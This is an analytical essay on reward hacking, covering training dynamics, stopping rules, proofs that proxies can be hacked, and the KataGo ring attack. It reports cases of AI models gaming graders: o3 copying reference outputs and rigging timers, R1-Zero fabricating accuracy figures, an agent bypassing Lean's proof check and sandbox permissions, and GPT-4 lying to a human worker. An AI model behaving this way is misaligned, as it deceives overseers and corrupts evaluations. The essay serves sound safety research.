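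They also designed several problem orders by hand, used the simulator to pick the best four, and trained real models on them. They compared these with four simpler orders: random, most easily hacked problems first, most easily hacked problems last, and easiest problems first. On average, the onset of cheating came 96.6 per cent later with the chosen orders. Before onset, the models also gave 4.7 per cent more honest correct answers.

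The loophole and the set of problems were the same in all eight cases. At equilibrium, the order of the problems would make no difference, so the result is good evidence that these runs were far from equilibrium. It shows that a better order can delay reward hacking, but not that it prevents it. The result also comes from only one family of models, and the researchers already knew about the loopholes.

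Putting easy problems first, a common practice, led to an earlier onset of cheating than many alternatives did. The paper suggests this happens because hard problems are then concentrated late in training, when the model has few honest successes on them to reinforce as an alternative to cheating. Lyu and colleagues' results on hard and easy problems support this explanation, but nobody has tested it directly in these runs.

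### When the policy grows certain

Training also changes what the policy will sample next. Suppose one answer makes up half of a policy's responses and an exploit makes up 1 in 10,000. Over 76,800 samples, the exploit would appear about eight times on average. If training raises the common answer to 99 per cent and shrinks all other answers in proportion, the exploit falls to 1 in 500,000 and would appear about 0.15 times on average. GRPO would also get no signal from 92 per cent of groups of eight responses, because they would contain only the common answer.

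The usual measure of how varied a policy's responses are is its entropy, H = −Σ π log π, which is zero when the policy is certain. Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy fell quickly early in training and that accuracy stopped improving once it had gone. They fitted accuracy R to the curve

R = −a exp(H) + b

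with a and b depending on the model and the data. When H reaches zero, accuracy can't rise above b − a.

On this account, entropy falls when training rewards what the policy already tends to produce, and rises when it rewards something rare. As a rare exploit takes over, entropy would therefore rise and then fall. If there are only two possible responses, entropy climbs from almost zero to 0.69 nats as the exploit's probability goes from one in a million to one half, then falls back towards zero as that probability approaches one.

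The curve describes runs in which nothing keeps the entropy up, so its ceiling probably reflects that way of training rather than a real limit on what a model can learn. When Cui and colleagues limited updates on the small share of tokens that reduced entropy most, the models kept more variety and became more accurate.

A loss of variety can either prevent reward hacking or entrench it. If the policy comes to favour an honest solution early, it may stop producing the exploit before the grader has ever rewarded it, and honest solutions may disappear in the same way if it favours the exploit first. Techniques that preserve entropy to improve reasoning probably also leave the policy able to sample rare exploits, including any that could replace an earlier exploit, as happened in Lyu and colleagues' runs.

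### The rise and fall of the true score

If training exploits a proxy gradually, there should be a best moment to stop. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured when that moment comes for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model, a network that scores responses, in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models as proxies on labels it produced, then optimised policies against these. The proxy scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

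They described the large model's score by two formulas, with d the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the second at d = exp(α/β − 1). According to Karwowski and colleagues' summary of the results, the fall was less pronounced with larger reward models and more data to train them.

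Rafailov and colleagues (2024) later found similar curves for methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Performance sometimes began to fall before the first pass through the data was complete.

These curves suit a proxy with many small errors that a policy can drift into, but they are less useful for a rare exploit. The exploit adds nothing to either score until the policy samples it, so a curve fitted to the first part of a run can't predict that the exploit will take over later.

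A fall in the true score isn't inevitable either. Karwowski and colleagues generated small decision problems, such as finding a route across a grid, and gave each a random true reward. They made proxies by mixing the true reward with another random one in different proportions. Stronger optimisation of the proxy lowered the true reward from its peak in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 combinations. That rate depends on how the researchers generated the rewards, so it isn't an estimate for real graders.

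### What a safe stopping rule has to know

Karwowski and colleagues also prove that stopping early enough avoids the drop. A reward in these problems is a list of numbers, one for each action in each situation, which can be pictured as an arrow. The angle between two arrows measures how much the rewards disagree, once differences that can't affect which policies score better are removed. If the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

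Suppose the designer knows that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy. A training step moves the policy in a direction at an angle φ to the proxy. In the worst case, the true reward lies on the far side of the proxy, at an angle of φ + θ to that direction. If φ + θ is less than 90 degrees, the step improves the true reward even in this case. This condition is equivalent to cos φ being greater than sin θ.

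The designer can check this without knowing the true reward, because cos φ is the proxy's gain per unit of distance moved, divided by the length of the proxy's arrow. At first the policy can move straight along the arrow, so cos φ is 1. When the policy reaches the limits of what is possible, it has to turn, and the gain per unit of distance falls. Training should stop when this gain drops below sin θ times its initial value. That threshold is half the initial gain for θ = 30 degrees and 87 per cent of it for θ = 60 degrees.

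In the experiments, the rule prevented the drop every time, but it also lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the true reward on average, depending on the size and type of problem. The rule is pessimistic because it stops training as soon as any possible true reward might start to fall, even though most would still be rising.

The guarantee depends on the designer's estimate of the angle between the proxy and the true reward. If the true angle is larger, the result can be as bad as having no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the way the proxy was learned, or by checking the proxy against a slow but accurate measure such as expert judgement. But an unknown exploit makes the true angle larger than it appears, so the estimate is most likely to fail when the designer needs it. The method also requires knowing how often the policy takes each action in each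 situation, which is hard to estimate in large environments.

A more practical rule is to stop when cheating appears. With an advantage of 0.1 per step, an exploit takes about 46 steps to grow from 1 per cent of responses to 50 per cent. At 1 per cent, a batch of 256 samples contains two or three examples, so a developer who checks every tenth batch would have time to react. This works only if the detector can recognise the cheat, which was possible in *SimHack* because the researchers had built the loopholes themselves.

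## Where does a capable AI system search better than a gas?

Finding an exploit is hard mostly because it takes a lot of trial and error, which a language model can sometimes avoid. It can read the task, infer how the grader works, recall known tricks from its training text and plan several steps ahead. A nitrogen molecule has no model of its container, so in this respect the pressure metaphor understates the risk.

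### One line of code

Suppose a model has to write a fast function that sorts a list, and the folder it works in also contains the scoring program. That program runs a slow reference version, stores the sorted list in a variable called "expected", then times the model's function and compares the two outputs. In Python, a function can read the variables of the program that called it, so the model's function can fetch the stored answer with one line of code and return it without sorting anything.

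An optimiser that varies its code at random would almost never write that line. If it builds lines from 1,000 common code fragments, and the exploit needs four particular fragments in the right order, only one line in a trillion is the exploit. A run of 76,800 samples then has about a 1 in 13 million chance of producing it. Getting three fragments right earns nothing, because the program crashes. A model that opens the scoring program can read the variable's name and has probably learned from its training text how to reach it, so it may need only one attempt.

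*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes a real case like this from METR's kernel test of o3. In one attempt, o3 immediately decided to copy the reference solution's output, and a comment in its code called this a "cheating route". The first version crashed because of a bug, which o3 fixed in the second. In later versions, o3 also tampered with the timer so that it could record any time it chose.

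A model that reasons must still produce an exploit before the grader can reward it. The reasoning is part of what the model samples, so it works by making the model more likely to produce the exploit. METR found that o3 tried to reward hack in between 1 and 2 per cent of its attempts on two sets of tasks. But o3 had already had extensive reinforcement learning, so we can't infer from these figures how often it would have tried this at the start of that training.

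### Reading the grader

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* measured how often 13 finished models use exploits when an honest solution is available. Its four families of tasks involve processing data, tracing faults through logs, speeding up a program and rebuilding a damaged dataset. The models could run commands and read and write files. Their instructions were to complete the task and didn't mention cheating or monitoring. An automatic classifier then flagged actions in each run's log such as reading the grader's private files, editing the scoring code or inventing results.

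In one task, o3 had to extract certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight commands to do honestly. It listed the folder's contents, noticed a metadata file that the instructions hadn't mentioned, and copied the answers from it in two commands. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small model and report its accuracy. It read the program that checked submissions, worked out that the program never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty file and made-up but plausible figures.

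Among models that show their reasoning, 72 per cent of the exploits came with an explicit rationale, often that the exploit was a sensible way to save time. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect what led to an action, but together with the logs it is good evidence that these models did not find the exploits by chance.

The table gives the exploit rates for nine of the models. The harder versions of the tasks contain the same exploits, but a typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12.

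| Model | Standard tasks | Harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All 13 models exploited the loophole more on the harder versions, much as Lyu and colleagues' policies exploited the judge more on hard maths problems. The loophole stayed the same size, but solving the task honestly took more effort.

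The two DeepSeek models make the most useful comparison because they share an architecture and the same initial training. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers, and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning straight from the base model. R1-Zero's exploit rate was more than 20 times as high as V3's. Reinforcement learning may have taught R1-Zero to look for exploits, or the example answers may have taught V3 not to use them, which is why the paper calls the comparison observational.

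The paper's confidence intervals fit about 275 scored runs per model, which means roughly 2 exploits by V3 and 38 by R1-Zero. A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance. The rates for individual task families are harder to trust. V3's reported rate of 0.4 per cent on data processing would require more than 200 runs in that family, but the study describes fewer than 100.

### Steps that only work together

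Some exploits need several actions that earn nothing separately. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to prove a theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted component called the kernel checks every proof. The agent switched on a debugging option that skips the kernel's check, submitted an invalid proof, and received full marks. Neither step would have worked alone, because the kernel would have rejected the invalid proof, and skipping the check gains nothing without an invalid proof to submit. A blind search has to hit on both steps at once, whereas a model that knows how Lean works can plan them together.

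Combinations like this were common in the runs that Zheng and colleagues studied. In 110 exploits, the agent gained access through one weakness and produced the score through another, and 106 of these combined different kinds of weakness. Typically the agent first took control of something the grader relied on, then used it to forge the score or to cause a failure that the grader counted as a pass.

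In the study, 314 of the 456 runs (69 per cent) contained at least one exploit. This figure isn't an estimate of how often agents cheat, although Zheng and colleagues say it confirms the scale of the problem. They started with more than 31,000 public runs from three benchmarks and labelled only these 456, which had to have a fixed version of the task and complete records of the agent's actions and the grading. A contributor proposed a label for each run and three annotators then reviewed it independently, so the labels are fairly careful. But the collection includes exploits that people had deliberately elicited as well as natural ones. The overall rate would be about 1 per cent if none of the unlabelled runs contained an exploit, and higher if any did.

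The median first exploit attempt came 60 per cent of the way through a run, and the median first success came at 76 per cent. Agents usually did some legitimate work first, whereas a gas leaks fastest at the start. They may have turned to exploits later because the legitimate route proved hard, or because they had learned more about their surroundings by then.

Agents can also find weaknesses outside the task. In a task based on the computer game Civilization VI, the agent lacked permission to write to the folder that held the graded answers. It found that the software managing its sandbox, the isolated environment it ran in, accepted commands without a password. It used that software to put a file in the folder, but the grader rejected the file and the agent scored 0. None of the task's files mentioned this software, so a designer who inspected only those files could not have found the weakness.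 In July 2026, agents under test reached real systems outside their test environment.

### What a model brings with it

Prior knowledge can make an old exploit reachable. Dharna and colleagues describe researchers who trained an agent to play NetHack, a dungeon game, with an extra reward based on what a language model judged to be progress. The agent had to find a character called the Oracle several levels down, which earlier methods often failed to do. It seemed to succeed 40 per cent of the time.

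The agent stayed on the first level and hunted for a yellow mould to kill and eat. Eating the mould makes the player hallucinate, so the monsters on the screen keep changing their appearance. Often, a monster next to the player eventually looked like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success accepted it.

The exploit had been available to every earlier algorithm tested in that environment, but none had found it. The researchers suspect that the language model's guidance led their agent to explore more deeply and so encounter rarer rules of the game. They haven't tested this explanation directly. If it is right, the agent reached the exploit because it searched better, while the flaw itself stayed the same.

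Knowledge can also lead a system away from an exploit. OpenAI researchers trained agents to play Minecraft, first on videos of people playing and then by reinforcement learning. A glitch in the recipe book made an item the player hadn't made appear in their inventory, and the reward counted this as success. An agent that had learned from a broad range of videos started using the glitch. It never got a working crafting table, so it couldn't make better tools.

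An agent that had learned only from the first few minutes of people's games didn't do this. The researchers think it already tended strongly to gather materials and make basic tools properly, which leads to larger rewards later. Both agents had the same reward and could use the same glitch, so the difference came from what they had learned beforehand.

In another case, researchers wanted to collect programming puzzles for every combination of skills. One language model wrote the puzzles, and a second labelled the skills that each one needed. The first model began to claim in comments that simple code required advanced skills, and the second repeated these claims in its labels. The researchers fixed this by hiding the comments. Unlike a container wall, a grader that reads text can be fooled by a false statement.

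Dharna and colleagues conclude that large pretrained models "supercharge" older kinds of failure. Their cases are evidence that such models make new kinds of exploit possible, but not that the models use exploits more often.

An AI system can also carry exploits from one task to another, whereas a gas molecule that escapes doesn't help the rest find a second hole. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* suggests that if the rewards are wrong on even some training tasks, a model may learn to think about the limits of its graders and do the same on new tasks. Consistent with this, Khalifa and colleagues' models went from cheating on a number puzzle to cheating on programming problems. Taylor and colleagues (2025), cited in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, also found that training models on many harmless reward hacks led them to exploit new settings.

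It isn't clear whether reinforcement learning would produce the same habit if every reward were correct. If flawed tasks are the only cause, developers could prevent the habit by fixing them. But training on hard problems also rewards persistence and attention to how the grader works, and these might lead to exploits even without flawed tasks.

### Does the model want the reward?

Alex Turner argued in December 2025 that people use "reward hacking" for two different behaviours. A model may find an unintended solution, such as writing the expected test answers into its program. Or it may seek reward for its own sake, for example by searching for whatever input makes its reward model give the highest score. According to Turner, almost all observed reward hacking is of the first kind.

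A model that cared about reward itself would have a reason to search every new grader for flaws, whereas a model that had merely learned some unintended solutions might use only those and similar ones.

Turner argued in 2022 that policy-gradient training wouldn't produce systems that mainly pursue reward for its own sake, and he thinks the evidence still supports this. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually nudged Claude towards modifying its own reward function. Claude did so in well under 1 per cent of trials.

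One reply is that models like o3 seem to aim to "solve the task" in a sense closer to scoring well than to doing what people intended. They sometimes invent methods that training never rewarded. Such a model could examine a grader closely without having reward as its goal, and it could be unsafe for much the same reasons as a model that does have that goal.

Other critics doubt that the distinction is clear. One model that had to minimise a program's running time overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. This looks like tampering with the reward, but the timer could also count as something the reward function observes, like a camera. Another objection is that a simple outer algorithm might create a network that does its own planning and aims for reward, so we can't infer what the trained system pursues from the simplicity of the training method.

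Turner accepts part of this. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, because language models already understand what reward is when reinforcement learning begins. He also acknowledges that different motives can produce the same behaviour, and that a model's written reasoning doesn't settle which motive produced it. When R1-Zero invented its accuracy figures, it may have been pursuing a high score or just trying to finish the task. Its motive matters less to what its search could reach than its having read the checker and seen what the checker left out.

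A model can also influence its own exploration during training, as Jang, Falck and colleagues discuss in *Exploration Hacking* (2026).

### When capable models leave exploits alone

A model that can find an exploit won't necessarily use it. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, the two Claude 4.5 models used no exploits on the standard tasks and completed 86 and 89 per cent of them, compared with 81 per cent for R1-Zero. Each had about 275 runs, so its true exploit rate could still be as high as 1.3 per cent. Their exploit rates rose slightly on the harder versions, and although these rises are too uncertain to mean much individually, they fit the pattern across all the models.

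One of Zheng and colleagues' tasks shows the same thing. Agents had to work out which telecom billing records belonged to the same customer. One agent built a program that did this from the records, while another found the hidden answers in a public code repository and copied them. Both received full reward. A gas would have leaked through a hole like this every time, but the first agent completed the task without using it.

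Closing holes also worked better than the pressure metaphor suggests. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested four defences: limiting access to files, protecting the scoring code and checking outputs strictly, verifying each step, and randomising intermediate outputs. Each alone cut the overall exploit rate from 6.5 per cent to between 3.8 and 5.2 per cent, and all four together cut it to 0.8 per cent. The share of tasks completed barely changed with all four in place.

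If the models had moved on to other exploits, the rate would have fallen much less. The classifier may have missed unfamiliar exploits, although a manual check of 50 unflagged runs found none. A more important limitation is that the models had no further training against the stronger defences. Lyu and colleagues did train policies against a patched judge, and when the patch blocked the pattern that had originally won, the policies soon turned to another.

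What we can learn from a test depends on the instructions the model was given. In one study, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found many cases of scheming, mostly after strongly nudging the models to achieve a goal by any means. Some models still schemed occasionally without the nudge. In a test of GPT-4, the model got a human worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers had suggested hiring someone and supplied the account. The model's own contribution was to tell the worker that it had a vision impairment.

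Instructions may also steer a model towards honest work. Zheng and colleagues ran agents 50 times on tasks with known weaknesses and gave them guidance on the honest solution. Their detection system flagged three runs as cheating, all of which they count as false alarms, and reached no verdict on another ten. They did no matching runs without the guidance, so we can't tell how many agents would have stayed honest anyway.

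## Is an exploit that training never reached still a danger?

On one view, a flaw in a grader is still a threat even if a finished training run never exploited it. The run missed it with one model, one starting point and one budget, but a later run, a stronger model or an outsider looking for weaknesses may find it. Someone who takes this view wants a grader's flaws fixed, or a proof that it has none.

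On the other view, only flaws that the actual training process can find matter. Every realistic proxy has more flaws than anyone can list, so a standard of no flaws is impossible to meet. Safety can then depend partly on the process being unable to find some of them, as Pope's argument about GPT-3 suggests. Much of the disagreement is about which optimisers to consider, because the first view includes ones that nobody has built yet.

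### What existence theorems prove

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved the best-known theorem supporting the first view in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values all three rooms equally, but the proxy gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this proxy is unhackable, because a higher score never leaves the owner with fewer clean rooms. Two points mean two or three clean rooms, one point means one or two, and no points mean zero or one.

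The same proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Suppose policy A always cleans the attic and nothing else, while policy B always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. A scores 1 on the proxy and B scores 0.9, even though B gives the owner 1.9 clean rooms on average and A gives only one.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this nearly always happens. A set of policies is *open*, roughly, if any policy in it can change slightly in every direction without leaving the set. If the available policies include an open set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. The result still holds if the available policies are limited to those that score close to the maximum, or to those that are nearly deterministic, because those sets also contain open sets.

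The reason is geometric. The proxy and the true reward can be pictured as arrows, as in Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule. If the arrows point in different directions, there is always a small step that raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

The step can be arbitrarily small, so the theorem doesn't show that the harm is large. In the house example, a robot that fully maximises the proxy cleans both the attic and the bedroom, which is better for the owner than either A or B.

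The result is more encouraging for a finite set of policies. As long as the policies don't all lie on a single line, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor a copy of the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the original proof had used this condition without stating it. For example, if the only policies are to clean the attic never, half the time or always, every reward ranks them in that order, in the reverse order or all equal, so any unhackable proxy is either trivial or a copy of the true ranking. The finite case is of limited use for language models, because their probabilities can vary continuously.

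Skalse and colleagues deliberately assume nothing about the path that optimisation takes. Their definition also counts harmless disagreements, such as a behaviour that scores badly on the proxy but would be wonderful for the designer. They note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, and that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". They suggest that future work should weight each disagreement by the probability that an optimiser encounters it, which would measure reachability. They also conclude that developers who optimise rewards have to prevent hacking by limiting the possible policies or controlling the optimisation. Their theorem therefore supports the first view, although one of these remedies belongs to the second.

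### Errors in a model of the world

An agent that plans or trains inside a *world model*, a learned simulator that predicts what will happen after each action, can also exploit the model's mistakes. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a matching result for these models. If the policies include an open set, an imperfect model ranks some pair of policies the wrong way round, unless it ranks them all correctly or all the policies are equally good in either the model or reality. For world models, a finite set of policies does not guarantee safety in general.

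The paper also limits how serious the mistakes can be. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1 points, and the model's probabilities for what happens next are never off by more than 1 percentage point in total. If the agent discounts the future so that roughly the next 11 steps count, the model can't rate one policy more than 1 point above another that is actually more than 1 point better. With errors of at most 0.01 percentage points, the same guarantee holds for 101 steps, so a model that is 100 times as accurate allows planning only about nine times as far ahead.

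This guarantee holds against any optimiser, however strong, because it limits the size of the flaws instead of relying on nobody finding them. A developer who distrusts arguments from reachability would want more results like this. But the horizon is short for a task with thousands of steps, and few developers could measure the worst error of a learned model of the real world.

### When does a proxy do harm?

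Maximising a proxy can make things worse overall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) studied when this happens, using a model in which value depends on many features of the world but the proxy includes only some of them. Resources in the model are limited, so an optimiser that fully maximises the proxy pushes every omitted feature to its lowest possible level.

To conclude that this is harmful, they assumed a condition called compactness. Roughly, it means that nobody can keep lowering one feature forever and make up for it with gains in others, because value eventually falls below any given level. Neth (2026) argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this condition is both too weak and too strong.

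Suppose value is happiness plus beauty, x + y, and the proxy is happiness alone. Neither can fall below 0, and limited resources keep 2ˣ + 2ʸ at or below 20. The proxy reaches its maximum at x = 4.25 and y = 0, where value is 4.25. This is a loss if the world started at x = 3 and y = 3, where value was 6, but a gain if it started at x = 2 and y = 2, where value was 4. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't be what makes a proxy harmful. It is also too strong a condition, because it rules out every measure of value that has a floor, and a proxy can do damage even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

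Neth instead proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It holds when the proxy omits some feature that is above its minimum today, and every possible world with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Whenever the condition holds, fully maximising the proxy will leave things worse than they were. The start at (3, 3) meets the condition, but the start at (2, 2) doesn't.

The result still concerns only the end of the process. From (3, 3), an optimiser could first raise happiness to about 3.6 without reducing beauty, which would lift value from 6 to about 6.6. Value falls only if the optimiser continues past that point. Neth acknowledges that the theorem does not show how fast an optimiser reaches the end, or by what route.

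These theorems don't give the probability that a particular training run will reach a harmful policy, but they do show that even a careful designer can't make a simple proxy with no flaws. Whether the remaining flaws matter is an empirical question, and some unusually clear evidence comes from the game of Go.

### The weakness in KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, capture groups of stones by surrounding them, and compete for territory. KataGo, for years the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself and is far better than any human. If KataGo has a weakness that its opponent can easily discover, self-play should in principle find it and training should remove it.

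In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for weaknesses that self-play had missed. They trained a second program, the attacker, purely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker's proxy objective is winning, and an exploit is a way to win without playing well.

The first exploit the researchers found tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer rules. This attacker won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead. Training it took about 20 days on one graphics chip, which the researchers estimated was 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

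The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the first attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version. But repeating the training produced a new attacker that exploited a much more serious weakness. This attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent until just before the capture.

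The new attacker won 97 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72 per cent when KataGo examined 10 million, which can take over an hour per move. Amateurs beat the attacker easily, so it didn't beat KataGo by becoming a better player.

### Why did self-play miss it?

Later estimates by Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, put the computation used to train KataGo at about ten times the attacker's, so a simple shortage of optimisation can't explain the weakness. They suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that only meets an opponent with the same strengths and blind spots gains little from exploring strange positions, and may settle on a way of judging groups of stones that fails badly for rings.

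Wang and colleagues also made several choices that helped their attacker find the weakness. The attacker started from random weights, partly so that it would look for weaknesses instead of becoming a stronger player. But a beginner loses practically every game against KataGo, and a learner that never wins learns little from the results. They therefore trained it first against an early, weak version of KataGo that didn't look ahead. Whenever the attacker won often enough, they moved it to a later version, and eventually they let KataGo look further ahead. The attacker also learned from lost games, because its network had to predict things besides the winner, such as who would own each part of the board.

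A purpose-built attacker therefore needed little compute to find the same ring weakness that self-play had missed with far more.

Finding an exploit once can also make it far easier to find again. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. One of the researchers, a Go expert, then learned the method by studying the attacker's games. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and he also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other people have since used the method against several other leading programs. The second view of the danger looked right for three years, until any strong player who had read about the exploit could use it.

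### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions with rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning. After extra training, it was winning again, taking 47 per cent of games in Wang and colleagues' first test of the improved program with a slightly different version of the same trick.

Tseng and colleagues tested this defence for longer and tried two others. In one of these, they alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds, training KataGo against each new attacker. The table shows how the undefended and defended programs did against attackers trained to beat them. Each attacker's computation includes that of any earlier attacker it was built on.

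| KataGo version | Positions examined per move | Attacker's computation as a share of KataGo's | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, undefended | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 13% | 47% |
| December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| May 2024, more such training | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| May 2024, more such training | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |

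The last defence replaced KataGo's type of network, which scans the board for local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new program reached the level of top professionals when allowed to search deeply, but a ring attack still beat it in 78 per cent of games.

The defences gave some protection. After the nine rounds, a new attacker that started from an early checkpoint won 81 per cent of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent at 4,096, and further training stopped helping. Defending against a known attack also took relatively little computation, as training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defenders over the nine rounds. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a secure program, but they didn't reach that point.

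The nine rounds also show that a failed search can be misleading. Three of the attackers did relatively poorly against the versions of KataGo they had trained against, which might have suggested that those versions were secure. But the final attacker, which trained for longer, beat all of those versions. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the three earlier attackers had got stuck.

These experiments strongly support the first view for systems that outsiders can study and train against. They are weaker evidence about ordinary reinforcement learning. A language model also trains against a mostly fixed grader, but the model can usually do some of the work honestly from the start, and nobody designs a series of easier graders to lead it to an exploit. If the attacker had started as a good Go player, it might have improved its ordinary play and never found the ring.

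### A thousand unlikely flaws

So far the argument has treated exploits one at a time, which makes reachability look more reassuring than it is. Suppose a grader has 1,000 flaws, and a given run has only a 0.1 per cent chance of finding each one. If the flaws are independent, the chance that the run finds none of them is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37 per cent. The chance that it finds at least one is therefore

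1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

A developer could correctly judge that the run would almost certainly miss any particular one of these flaws, and still expect it to find at least one of them. This restores much of the pressure metaphor's force, because the number of flaws has the same effect as the number of molecules, which made the nitrogen's first escape almost immediate.

Patching the flaws one by one makes little difference. Removing 100 of the 1,000 only lowers the chance to 59 per cent, and removing 900 still leaves it at about 10 per cent. With all 1,000 in place, the overall chance would be 1 per cent if each flaw's chance were about 1 in 100,000.

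In practice, some flaws will be easier to find than others. One flaw with a 50 per cent chance of being found adds as much risk as about 700 flaws with a 0.1 per cent chance each. It therefore makes sense to fix the flaws that are easiest to find first, although another exploit may then replace them, as happened when Lyu and colleagues blocked the winning pattern.

Nobody knows how many flaws a real grader has or how likely a run is to find each one, so the 63 per cent is an illustration. It also depends heavily on assuming that the run finds each flaw independently of the others. In every row of the next table, each flaw has the same 0.1 per cent chance of being found on average.

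| How the 1,000 flaws are related | Chance that a run finds at least one |
|---|---|
| All have the same cause, so a run finds all or none | 0.1% |
| They form 100 groups of ten, and a run finds a whole group or none of it | 9.5% |
| In one run in ten, each has a 1% chance; in other runs, none can be found | 10% |
| They are independent | 63% |
| A run always finds exactly one | 100% |

In every row, each run finds one flaw on average. When flaws share a cause, fewer runs exploit any flaws, but those that do exploit more of them. In the first row, 999 out of 1,000 runs find no flaws and the remaining run finds them all.

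The third row is perhaps the most worrying for a developer. The one run in ten might involve an unusually capable model, or training data that happened to explain how the grader works. In that case, the developer can infer little about the next run from a long record of clean runs with weaker models.

### One flaw or many?

Correlation also affects what a patch can achieve. If 1,000 exploits come from one mistake, correcting that mistake removes them all, but blocking the one exploit someone has noticed leaves the other 999. When the ring attack became known, people asked which kind of fix KataGo needed. According to the essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, the program might have almost the right concepts with one or two bugs, or it might have so many errors that a new attacker can always find one.

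The evidence since then suggests something in between. Nearly all the reliable attacks that Tseng and colleagues found used rings, so the flaws are closely related. But the rings differ in size, position and the stones they enclose, and a defence against one kind often fails against another, although a person would find them all equally easy to handle. In a comment on *Beyond the board*, one of KataGo's developers says that the number of possible ring situations is combinatorially large. An attacker settles on a more or less arbitrary one, because it has little reason to look for others once it has found one that works.

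KataGo's developer had suggested that the common cause was the type of network, which might learn to use local patterns to judge whether a group is safe, and that these patterns fail for large groups. The vision transformer was a test of this idea, and its failure makes the explanation unlikely. The cause may lie in self-play or in deep learning more generally. Until somebody identifies it, developers can only patch individual versions.

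KataGo also had a weakness that didn't involve rings. One of Tseng and colleagues' attackers exploited it to win 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 version, which searched 512 positions per move. The attacker tricked KataGo into giving away two stones for no benefit, then used a rule against repeating positions to stop KataGo from recapturing. The attacker used just 6 per cent of KataGo's computation.

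### Can safety rest on a weak optimiser?

The second view also has supporters among people who disagree about much else. One critic of Turner's 2022 argument that reinforcement learning wouldn't produce reward-seekers agreed that an alignment strategy might use the fact that gradient descent doesn't find the best solution, and said that people working on alignment at AI companies already discuss this a good deal. But the critic was sceptical of most of the concrete proposals. If one model scores better than another, that is a strong reason to expect training to produce the better-scoring one, and the general fact that training is imperfect doesn't cancel that reason. Someone who wants to rely on a limit of training has to say which limit and why it applies to the exploit in question.

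In Turner's example, training has rewarded an agent with one point for each raspberry it reaches. The agent then encounters a maze with a blueberry worth 100 points. If it never enters the maze, training never rewards the blueberry, and the agent keeps looking for raspberries. Another reader replied that an agent able to foresee the effects of its own training would also foresee the 100 points and go straight for the blueberry.

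Turner answered that such an agent might foresee the reward and still avoid the maze, to keep training from changing what it wants. That is possible, but it makes safety depend on the agent's goals. The limit is more dependable for an agent that learns only from what it has tried. The example therefore supports the second view much more strongly for simple learners than for systems that plan.

Limits on search also tend to weaken over time. Neth expects the optimisation applied to AI systems to grow if computing power keeps increasing. The thousand independent flaws show how quickly that growth could matter.

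| Chance of finding each flaw | Chance of finding at least one of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.001% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 63% |
| 1% | 99.996% |

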